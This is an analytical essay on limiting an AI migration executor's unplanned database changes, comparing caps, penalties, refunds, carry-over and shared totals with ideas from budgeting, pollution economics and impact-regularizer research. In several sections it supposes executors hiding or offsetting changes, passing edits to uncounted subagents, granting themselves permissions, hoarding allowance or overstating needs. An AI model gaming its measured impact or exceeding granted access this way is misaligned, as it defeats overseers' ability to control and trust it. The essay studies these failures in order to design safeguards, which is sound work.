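Annual budgets give a legislature regular control over what agencies do, and letting agencies carry over unspent money weakens that control. Fichtner acknowledges that carry-over accounts could become "rat holes" where money escapes scrutiny, and proposes midyear reviews in which agencies explain any expected surplus. Fichtner reports some success with similar reviews in Oklahoma and Taiwan.

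A deadline can also get a useful project finished. Chicago Booth Review (2013) lists procrastination among the risks of carry-over, alongside the loss of congressional control. Liebman and Mahoney's model leaves out this benefit of deadlines, so its 13% estimate may be too high.

An agency will save only if it expects to keep the savings. The economists prove that if Congress can't commit to letting the agency keep them, it will cut the next budget by whatever the agency carried over, so the agency will never carry anything over. Congress has faced pressure to take savings back: in 2008, Senator Tom Coburn criticized the Justice Department for keeping its unspent money instead of returning it to taxpayers. But Congress's promise doesn't have to be completely reliable. In the model, even a 25% chance that Congress keeps its word produces more than half of the full gain, because the agency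 would otherwise spend the money in late September on something nearly useless.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much unspent money an agency should be able to keep. Fichtner would let the parts of an agency carry over up to 5% of their contract budgets, keep only half of any balance that remained a year later, and require them to use the money within two years. Those limits prevent large balances from building up, but in Liebman and Mahoney's model, taking any share of the savings gives the agency a reason to spend on things worth less than they cost. Fichtner's rules would therefore bring back some of the September rush in exchange for more control.

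### Error budgets

Sometimes the people who set an allowance want others to use it. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) describes the *error budget*, the amount of failure a service is allowed. A service with a 99.9% availability target has an error budget of 0.1%, or about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Developers can use this margin to release new features, which is the most common way to break a working service, and a month with no failures may mean that they were too cautious. If they use up the budget, they stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service has recovered.

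Google went further with Chubby, a service that other Google systems use to coordinate with one another. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers began to build systems that couldn't work without it. When it failed, those systems failed too, and users noticed. So Chubby's operators decided to keep it from being much more reliable than promised. If it hasn't had enough real failures in a quarter, they briefly shut it down on purpose, which reveals the systems that depend on it too heavily.

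Something similar could happen with a migration executor. If it makes almost no unplanned changes for a year, colleagues may write scripts that break as soon as it renames a field. This is a reason for the manager to schedule a harmless test change, but it doesn't justify letting the executor choose 20 changes of its own. Chubby's operators choose when to shut it down, can bring it back, and stop once they have used the agreed downtime. Unlike a count of changes, the error budget also measures the harm itself, in minutes of lost service.

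### Would an AI agent have the same reasons?

**Expiry** is the easiest explanation to apply to an executor, because it requires no goal beyond a better score on the current job. An executor's standards fall near the end of a job for the same reason an agency's fall in September. The main difference is that an executor can run out of changes that help, while an agency nearly always has something left to buy. An executor also has no purchasing staff to overwork, so its late changes may be less careless than an agency's late contracts, though the people reviewing those changes could still be overwhelmed.

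The ratchet requires an executor that cares about its future allowances. An executor scored only on the current migration will ignore how its use of the allowance affects the next one, however much the manager cuts the cap. But an executor can acquire this concern through training, without fearing cuts. If developers train it on long series of jobs, add up its rewards over each series, and base each new cap on past use, training will favor executors that pad their use early on.

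An agent has a **taste for spending** only if deviation serves one of its goals. Niskanen's managers gain pay and influence from a bigger budget, but an executor gains nothing from an extra database change unless it has some further aim. An executor trying to gain wider access to the firm's systems would have such an aim, because it could use unplanned changes to give itself permissions. An executor whose training had rewarded it for looking busy would have one too.

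**Parkinson's law** might apply to an executor through habits it learned in training, much as the people in Aronson and Gerard's experiment kept working slowly after the extra time was gone. Experiments on language models have had mixed results. Lamb and colleagues' agents took more steps when they were allowed more, but Liu and colleagues' search agent stopped far short of its larger limits.

A manager could tell some of these causes apart by assigning a job that needs no unplanned changes and gains nothing from them. An executor that uses its allowance only because it would otherwise expire has no reason to make any changes on this job. One that makes 20 anyway may be protecting its next allowance, serving another goal or following a habit. If it stops when the manager fixes all future caps in advance, it was probably protecting its next allowance. If it continues, the manager should look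 at what the changes have in common, especially if many of them give the executor more access.

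## Choosing how to treat unspent allowance

When a job ends with some of the allowance unused, the manager can let the remainder lapse, give the executor credit for it, or add it to the next job's allowance. The manager can also set no allowance and penalize every change. The same executor plans quite differently under each rule. Which rule works best depends mainly on how the harm grows as changes add up, and on whether the executor can lower its count of changes without doing less harm.

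### The same executor on three jobs

In the two jobs from earlier, $x$ unplanned changes save $30x - x^2$ and $60x - x^2$ minutes. Suppose there is a third job, on which they save $100x - x^2$. As before, each change also takes eight minutes of other people's time, which the executor's score leaves out. A manager who could see each job's curve beforehand would want 11, 26 and 46 changes, respectively.

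With a cap of 20 changes and no credit for unused ones, the executor makes 15, 20 and 20 changes. With a penalty of 20 minutes per change and no cap, it makes 5, 20 and 40. If the manager keeps the cap of 20 but adds eight minutes to the score for each unused change, the total credit is $8(20 - x)$, where $x$ is the number of changes made. Below the cap, this has the same effect as a penalty of eight minutes per change, so the executor makes 11, 20 and 20.

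The table shows the average net saving in minutes if the three jobs are equally common. In the last column, harm rises to 100 minutes for each change after the twentieth, perhaps because reviewers can read only 20 changes per job and mistakes in the rest reach customers.

| Rule | $30x - x^2$ | $60x - x^2$ | $100x - x^2$ | Net saving, steady harm | Net saving, harm jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
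| Cap of 20, no credit | 15 | 20 | 20 | 728 | 728 |
| Price of 20 | 5 | 20 | 40 | 935 | 322 |
| Cap of 20, refund of 8 | 11 | 20 | 20 | 734 | 734 |
| Price of 8 | 11 | 26 | 46 | 971 | −10 |

The price of eight does best in the steady-harm column because it matches that harm exactly, but it is the worst rule if the harm jumps. The refund matters much less than the cap or the price. It removes four wasteful changes on the smallest job, which improves the result by 16 minutes there and by about five minutes on average.

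### When a price does better than a cap

In 1974, Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, asked whether a planner should order a producer to make a fixed amount of something or name a price and let the producer choose the amount. If the planner knew all the costs and benefits, the two methods would give the same result. If the planner is unsure of the costs, a price lets output adapt to them, while an order keeps output certain whatever it turns out to cost. The expected advantage of the best price over the best fixed amount is approximately

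$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2 B''}{2C''^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{2C''}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the planner's error about marginal cost, $C''$ is the slope of marginal cost, and $B''$ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. The price is better if $C'' + B''$ is positive.

In the migration, the thing to produce is changes avoided. Avoiding one costs the time it would have saved and spares people the harm it would have done. Let the marginal saving fall by $g$ minutes with each further change and the marginal harm rise by $h$. The formula becomes

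$$\Delta \approx \frac{\sigma^2\,(g - h)}{2g^2}.$$

On these jobs $g$ is 2, so a price does better if each further change raises the marginal harm by less than two minutes. If the marginal harm is constant, $h$ is zero and a price does better by about 206 minutes per job than requiring the same number of changes, about 28, on every job.

That comparison somewhat understates how well caps work, because an executor can stop below a cap but not below an order. With steady harm, the best cap is 46. Under it, the executor makes 15, 30 and 46 changes, for a net saving of 960 minutes, only 11 less than with the best price. A loose cap works this well here because each change does little harm and the savings from further changes shrink quickly. It would do much worse on a job with many tiny improvements left to make.

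Weitzman's examples of sharply rising harm include pollution reaching the level that makes a river unfit for swimming, and a shortage of specialized ball bearings that stops a whole production line. A migration can have similar thresholds. For example, the firm's script for undoing a failed migration might work with a few renamed fields but break with too many.

Weitzman also thinks prices can go badly wrong more often than quantities. Setting the price four minutes too low leads to two extra changes if the marginal saving falls by two minutes per change, but 40 if it falls by a tenth of a minute. Prices look better when a planner controls many producers whose costs vary independently. A firm running a hundred migrations can let busy and quiet jobs average out if its main concern is the reviewers' total workload, but not if each customer's database is separately at risk of disaster.

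A mixture of a cap and a price can do at least as well as either alone, since each is a special case of the mixture. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) traces this observation to 1976 work by Marc Roberts and Michael Spence. The cap with a refund is one such mixture. Another is a price that rises with use, which *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* (Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton, 2010) studies for polluting firms. The paper shows that under certain conditions the best scheme has infinitely many steps, so the price rises in a straight line.

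If the manager sets a penalty of eight minutes for each of the first 20 changes and 100 minutes for each later one, the executor makes 11, 20 and 20 changes, as it does with the refund. The two rules give different results on a huge job where $x$ changes save $200x - x^2$ minutes. The cap stops the executor at 20 changes, but under the rising penalty it makes 50. The extra 30 are worth making if 100 minutes is a good estimate of the harm each one does, but the cap is safer if the manager made the number up.

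### Penalties for impact

Research on side effects has mostly used prices. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form:

$$R(s_t) = R_{\text{spec}}(s_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t).$$

The agent gets the reward the designer specified, $R_{\text{spec}}$, minus a penalty for the distance $d$ between the actual state of the world $s_t$ and a baseline state $b_t$, such as what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The weight $\lambda$ sets how heavily that distance is penalized.

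A well-known version is *attainable utility preservation*, which penalizes an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals. The designer picks some auxiliary rewards, which need have nothing to do with the task. For each auxiliary reward $i$, let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most the agent could go on to earn after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ stand for doing nothing. If there are $n$ such rewards, the agent's reward is

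$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

In a migration, deleting the only copy of a table would leave the executor unable to achieve any goal that needs those records. Renaming a field would barely matter, because the executor could rename it back. Gains in ability count as well as losses, so an executor that gave itself administrator rights would incur a penalty because it could then do more.

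In 2020, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested this in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of living cells grow and die on a large grid. The agent earned reward for tasks such as creating gray cells in marked areas. Its reward ignored green cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far it disturbed them. They used a single auxiliary reward, which came from a small network trained on the agent's random exploration. On one of the easier tasks, they varied the price:

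| Final value of $\lambda$ | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

As a rule of thumb, disturbing one green pattern adds four to the score. The lowest penalty roughly halved the side effects and reduced the agent's reward by 2%, so much of the damage must have gained it almost nothing. Higher penalties mostly made the agent less active, until it stopped moving.

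Results with the low penalty varied between tasks. On a task with cells that appeared at random, the penalized agent earned 11% more reward than the ordinary one and caused 39% as many side effects. On a task that involved removing red cells, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects. A simpler penalty on every changed cell prevented far more, but that agent earned less reward.

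### Finding the right price

Designers often start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that lowering it in fixed steps can jump straight from a value that causes inaction to one that allows unsafe behavior. In the first migration example, option A makes 4 changes, B 12, C 20 and D 35. The executor chooses A if the price is above 15 minutes per change, D if it is below about 2.6, and B in between. A manager who starts at 17 minutes and lowers the price by 15 goes straight from A to D, skipping B.

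An agent that faces a fixed penalty per change will never choose option C, whatever the size of the penalty. C makes eight more changes than B to save ten minutes, and moving from C to D saves more time per extra change, so any penalty low enough to make C better than B makes D better still. A cap of 20 changes, however, leads the agent to choose C. *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?* (Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2020) shows that, in general, every plan that is best under some penalty is also best under some cap, but some plans are best only under a cap, because a cap can select plans that cause a lot of impact for very little gain.

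TurnTrout also works out how far a designer can safely loosen the control. Let $u$ be a plan's score, between 0 and 1, and $I$ its impact. An agent with an allowance $R$ either maximizes $u$ subject to $I \le R$, or maximizes $u - I/R$, which replaces the limit with a penalty of $1/R$ per unit of impact. Suppose every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan scores at least 0.3 more than the worst. Under the penalty, the agent is sure to choose some reasonable plan before $R$ reaches a third of the value at which it could choose a catastrophic one. The designer can therefore start with a low $R$ and raise it gradually, with a threefold margin for error.

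Under the same assumptions, a cap guarantees a tenfold margin in the worst case, because only the ratio of the impacts matters. TurnTrout expects a penalty on impact to keep catastrophes further away in practice. With either method, an allowance of "1" means nothing without a unit, so TurnTrout suggests starting with the impact of making a single paperclip and increasing the allowance in steps of that size.

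A reader, Donald Hobson, objected that an agent might find a plan with an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$. No ordinary penalty would deter it, so Hobson preferred a constraint. TurnTrout replied that utility in the model never exceeds 1, and said there were good theoretical reasons to avoid constraints but didn't explain them in that exchange.

The reply works within the model. If no plan can score above 1, then any plan with impact greater than $R$ has a net score below zero, and doing nothing is better. A bounded score therefore makes the penalty act as a cap too. If an approved plan takes nine hours, no set of changes can save more than 540 minutes, so an executor penalized 20 minutes per change will never make more than 27. Hobson's objection still applies to scores without a natural ceiling, such as revenue or the number of customers reached. A designer who uses a penalty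 with such scores should probably add a cap.

A cap also limits agents that aren't weighing gains against penalties. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes two research agents that got stuck asking each other for clarification and ran for eleven days, until a $47,000 bill arrived. A penalty would have lowered these agents' scores without stopping the loop.

### Lower counts without less harm

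A price or a refund rewards a low measurement, and an executor has other ways to get one besides being careful.

An agent penalized for its impact can end up doing nothing, because in some environments almost any action has large and unpredictable effects, and even ordinary actions measure as high impact. Lindner and colleagues argue that this problem gets worse as agents become better at prediction, since a more capable agent foresees more of the consequences it will be penalized for. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, as it would be for an agent driving a car on a highway.

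An agent can also undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In Victoria Krakovna and colleagues' example, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Comparing each step only with doing nothing at that step removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to make useful repairs. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping is immediately penalized for the vase that the wind will knock over, and closing the door behind it doesn't reduce the penalty.

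The manager of the migration faces this choice when deciding what to count. If the count is the final difference between the old and new databases, the executor can lower it by reversing a repair after the completeness check has passed. If every edit counts, deleting a temporary table adds a second change, so the executor may leave it there. Adding one to the count when a temporary table is created and subtracting one when it is deleted would solve this, but someone has to think of each such case in advance.

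Finally, an agent can move its impact elsewhere. *Subagents and impact measures* shows that an agent can reduce a penalty on its own future abilities by building a subagent or by restricting what it can do later. More simply, a migration executor could give the extra edits to another agent whose changes nobody counts. Ye and Tan prevent this for tokens, tool calls and money by requiring that the budgets an agent hands out fit within its own. The same rule would work for unplanned changes if software outside the agents counted them.

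### Giving no credit for what is left

A cap without credit avoids some of these incentives because the executor gains nothing from a lower count as such. It does gain from a lower count if it has run out of allowance. The table shows roughly how many minutes the executor's score would rise if it could hide one change:

| Rule | $30x - x^2$ | $60x - x^2$ | $100x - x^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 20, no credit | 0 | 20 | 60 |
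| Price of 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Cap of 20, refund of 8 | 8 | 20 | 60 |

These figures also determine which necessary repairs the executor will skip. Suppose it finds a misspelled surname that matters a good deal to the customer, but correcting it is worth only five minutes to the executor's score. The executor will correct the name only under the first rule on the smallest job, where it has five changes to spare. In every other cell of the table, the correction would take more than five minutes off its score in refunds, charges or lost opportunities.

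A cap without credit therefore keeps the count accurate and gets small repairs done only while it is loose, but a loose cap also permits the most waste. This trade-off looks good on the smallest job, because one hidden change could easily do more damage than the four wasteful ones. It would be less clearly worthwhile on the job with the longer tail of small gains, where the 16 wasteful changes would lose 64 minutes.

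Lamb and colleagues found little difference in success between rewards that gave credit for unspent allowance and rewards that didn't, so performance gives little reason to prefer either, at least for budgets of effort. The case for giving no credit is strongest when the manager can't check the count of how much was used and can't list every necessary repair. When software does the counting and the task is well defined, a modest credit is probably safe and prevents some waste.

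### Giving no reward for what extra changes buy

An executor that gets no credit for unspent allowance will still make a change for any gain, however small. The manager can instead remove the gain by scoring only whether the job meets its Monday deadline.

This design differs from a cap without credit, although both could be described as "no reward for unused allowance". Here, saved minutes still count, so the executor has a reason to keep going. Under a cap without credit, it has no reason either to continue or to stop once the necessary repairs are done, and most of its equally good plans may be close to the limit, as an earlier calculation showed.

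Ending the job as soon as it is done keeps the executor from using up its allowance afterward. A contract of the kind Ye and Tan describe is fulfilled once enough of its success conditions hold, and the system then releases the remaining resources. The executor could still make optional changes before completing the last required step, so the manager may want the required steps to come first.

A more thorough solution is to make low deviation a strict second criterion. The executor first finds the plans with the best task score, then picks the one with the fewest changes. Researchers call this a *lexicographic* ordering, because a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) gives learning algorithms for this ordering and proves that they converge to policies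 that are optimal under it. The executor never gives up task score to reduce deviation, so unlike a penalty for deviation, the second criterion will not lead to inaction when the best score requires action.

It has almost no effect if the task score is continuous. On the job that saves $60x - x^2$ minutes, each change up to the cap raises the score, so there are no ties to break and the executor makes all 20. There are also no ties for the executor with bounded utility described earlier, because every extra backup table raises its chance of success a little.

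Noise causes a similar problem. An executor that estimates each plan's score by simulation will get slightly different results for equally good plans, and it will pick the one with the most favorable error. If there are many optional changes, this is close to picking a permitted plan at random, so the executor will usually come close to its limit.

*Thresholded* lexicographic methods treat all scores above a set level as equal, which restores the ties. Peter Vamplew and colleagues have applied them to agents that are meant to have low impact. In the migration, the executor would solve

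$$\text{minimize } D \quad\text{subject to } V \ge \tau,$$

where $D$ is the number of changes, $V$ the task score and $\tau$ the threshold. If it has to save at least 200 minutes, it makes 10, 4 and 3 changes on the three jobs. This is economical, but it makes the fewest changes on the jobs where they are most useful. The manager should choose it only if savings beyond 200 minutes really have little value.

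A threshold relative to the best available score fits these jobs better. Suppose the executor first finds the best saving it can achieve under the cap of 20, then takes the plan with the fewest changes that comes within 16 minutes of that saving. It makes 11, 20 and 20 changes, the same as with the refund of eight. With a tolerance of 50 minutes, it makes 8, 18 and 20. The rule removes the most changes where they add the least to the saving. The slack that Saisubramanian and colleagues allow works in much the same way. The rule also tolerates errors in the estimates, as long as they are smaller than the tolerance. SatisfIA's agents could similarly prefer fewer changes within their target range.

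Learning such a policy is harder than writing down the rule. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, note that the few earlier methods lacked guarantees because the usual step-by-step equation for planning does not apply to these problems. In practice, some agents never reached the goal. They propose fixes and a different algorithm that updates the policy directly, which they say could solve these problems.

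Preferring fewer changes also gives an agent back some of the motive to hide changes or to skip repairs that the task's score doesn't measure. The second criterion therefore needs a reliable count of changes and a good definition of success, as a penalty on each change does.

### Letting the executor save for the next job

Carry-over gives unused changes a value without paying for them, and it lets the executor move allowance to jobs where it is more useful. Suppose the smallest of the three jobs comes first and the largest second, each with a cap of 20. If the executor knows both curves and can carry changes over, it divides the 40 so that the last change on each job saves about the same:

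| Rule | First job | Second job | Total net saving, steady harm | Total net saving, harm jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caps of 20 | 15 | 20 | 1,545 | 1,545 |
| Carry-over | 3 | 37 | 2,092 | 528 |
| Price of 8 | 11 | 46 | 2,237 | −155 |

Carry-over comes second in both columns, which fits a result Weitzman proves in a two-period model of pollution control. In the model, firms know their costs in both periods and the regulator doesn't. Either a fixed price or a fixed quantity then always does better than letting firms save and borrow permits, and the original formula determines which. The table shows why. Carry-over allows less variation in the number of changes than a price does where steady harm makes variation useful, and it still allows some where a jump in harm makes variation dangerous.

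This result comes from comparing well-chosen instruments in a simple model that omits the last-minute spending carry-over reduced at the US Department of Justice. But *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* suggests that regulators should allow saving for pollutants that build up over time. An executor's token bill is somewhat like those pollutants because only the total matters, which isn't true of unplanned changes to separate databases.

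The table also shows the executor hoarding changes. It makes only three on the first job, although 11 were worth making, because it expects each saved change to be worth about 25 minutes later. It would also skip any repair worth less than 25 minutes to its score. A manager might mistake the first job's low count for restraint, and then find 37 changes in the second. A ceiling on savings would limit this. If the executor could carry over at most five changes, it could make no more than 25 changes on the second job.

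### Holding part of the allowance back

Another approach is to give the executor a small allowance, say five changes, and keep 15 in reserve. The executor gets the reserve if it explains in writing why it needs more. The request gives the manager a warning sign that a single cap of 20 would not, along with a reason that a reviewer can check.

The executor has a motive to overstate its needs. Weitzman observes that self-interested producers have an incentive to distort what they report during planning, whether planners use prices or quantities. Disguising the facts is much harder once work is under way, if the planner can measure outputs and costs accurately. So the manager should rely as far as possible on what happened rather than on the executor's forecast.

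An executor with five changes and access to the reserve gains 100, 525 and 1,125 minutes on the three jobs by claiming a need that doesn't exist. If the manager checks one request in ten and deducts minutes from the executor's score for each false claim found, the deduction has to exceed 1,000 minutes on the smallest job and 11,250 on the largest to deter false claims. A deduction that large would also discourage honest requests if reviewers sometimes mistake a real need for a false one. Making the executor wait for approval has a similar drawback, because the delay penalizes real repairs as well as invented ones.

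The manager could instead release the reserve based on evidence that the executor doesn't produce. For example, if a separate program finds 40 dates that don't parse, that program can authorize one change to fix them. The executor then can't obtain the change by exaggerating the problem, but it must also be prevented from corrupting the data to create the evidence. This works for errors that a program can recognize, and the manager would still have to judge the rest.

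### One total for many jobs

All these rules try to stop an executor from using allowance that it doesn't need. Alexander Frankel's *Aligned Delegation* (2014) suggests a setting in which the manager can let the executor use all of its allowance. The paper studies a principal who delegates many decisions to a better-informed agent without knowing exactly what the agent wants, and who looks for rules that work well even with the worst agent it might face.

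In an example from Frankel's 2011 draft, a teacher knows how well each student did but may be too generous or too strict. The school lets the teacher give any grades that average 3.0. If the bias is the same for every student, it stops mattering, because a generous teacher can't raise one grade without lowering another.

To see why, let $\theta_i$ be the right grade for student $i$, and suppose the teacher would like to give $\theta_i + \beta$, with a loss equal to the square of any departure from that. If the $N$ grades must add up to $S$, the teacher's best choice is

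$$a_i = \theta_i + \frac{1}{N}\Big(S - \sum_j \theta_j\Big).$$

The bias $\beta$ has dropped out. The teacher gives exactly the grades that the school would have chosen for the same total.

The migration executor has a constant bias of this kind, since it leaves out the same eight minutes for every change. With a single total of 83 changes for the three jobs, it makes 11, 26 and 46, as the manager would choose. With a total of 60, it makes about 3, 18 and 38, and the average net saving is 912 minutes, compared with 728 for a separate cap of 20 on each job. Using the whole allowance does no harm by itself here, because the manager set the total and the executor only decides where the changes go.

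Listokin, in the *Yale Law Journal*, makes a similar case for fixed public budgets. If Congress thinks the National Science Foundation is inclined to fund too much research but is good at judging proposals, it should give the foundation a fixed sum and let it pick the projects. Setting a fixed total also requires less knowledge of the agent than setting a bonus does. As Frankel notes, a conscientious teacher might ignore a bonus and an apathetic one might care only about the bonus, so a school that doesn't know which it has can't set the right amount. A manager choosing $\lambda$ for an unfamiliar executor faces much the same problem.

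The method fails if the bias isn't constant. A teacher who likes to give everyone a B, or to give many A's and many D's, can satisfy the average and still grade badly. For teachers who may have either tendency, Frankel proposes fixing the sum of the squared grades as well as the sum of the grades. In the migration, the bias grows if harm jumps after 20 changes to one database, and the total limit of 60 still lets the executor make 38 changes there. The manager could use a simpler remedy and keep a limit on each job alongside the total.

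Frankel also describes a stricter rule in which the agent only ranks the cases. The manager could set aside allowances of 5, 15 and 40 changes and ask the executor which job should get which. An executor that gains more from extra changes on larger jobs will rank them honestly, whatever its other preferences. The average net saving is 907 minutes, almost as much as when the executor divides 60 changes freely, and the manager knows in advance that no job will get more than 40 changes. If jobs arrive one at a time, the executor can pick an allowance for each and cross it off the list, but it would sometimes choose wrongly because it wouldn't know what the later jobs were like.

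### A cap that is acceptable every time

The manager can also assume the executor will use the whole allowance and set the cap accordingly, rather than predict how much it will use. If each change has a 1% chance of causing unnoticed damage, as assumed earlier, a manager who would accept a 10% risk per migration should set the cap at 10 changes, where the risk is 9.6%.

A lower cap stops more legitimate work, but perhaps not much more. Suppose real surprises occur independently and average 4.5 per job. An executor that makes only necessary repairs would then need more than 10 changes in about one job in 150, though a cap of five would stop it in 30% of jobs. The manager who set the cap at 20 to allow for a bad day therefore got very little more protection against interruptions than a cap of 10 would have given.

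The executor may use its 10 changes to save time before the surprises occur, and then it will stop far more often. A separate count for repairs that an independent check has authorized would prevent this. The cap on optional changes could then be much smaller, or zero if speed isn't important.

This approach works equally well whether the executor seeks out small gains, breaks ties at random or follows a habit. It does need a realistic estimate of harm, and 1% may be too low for changes that an optimizer selects. If those changes are three times as risky, 10 of them carry a 26% risk, and the cap would have to fall to three to keep the risk below 10%. Two jobs in three would exceed that cap through necessary repairs alone. To check the estimate, the manager can start with a low cap, have someone inspect every change, and raise the cap only if the changes the executor chooses prove about as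 harmless as the engineers' own.
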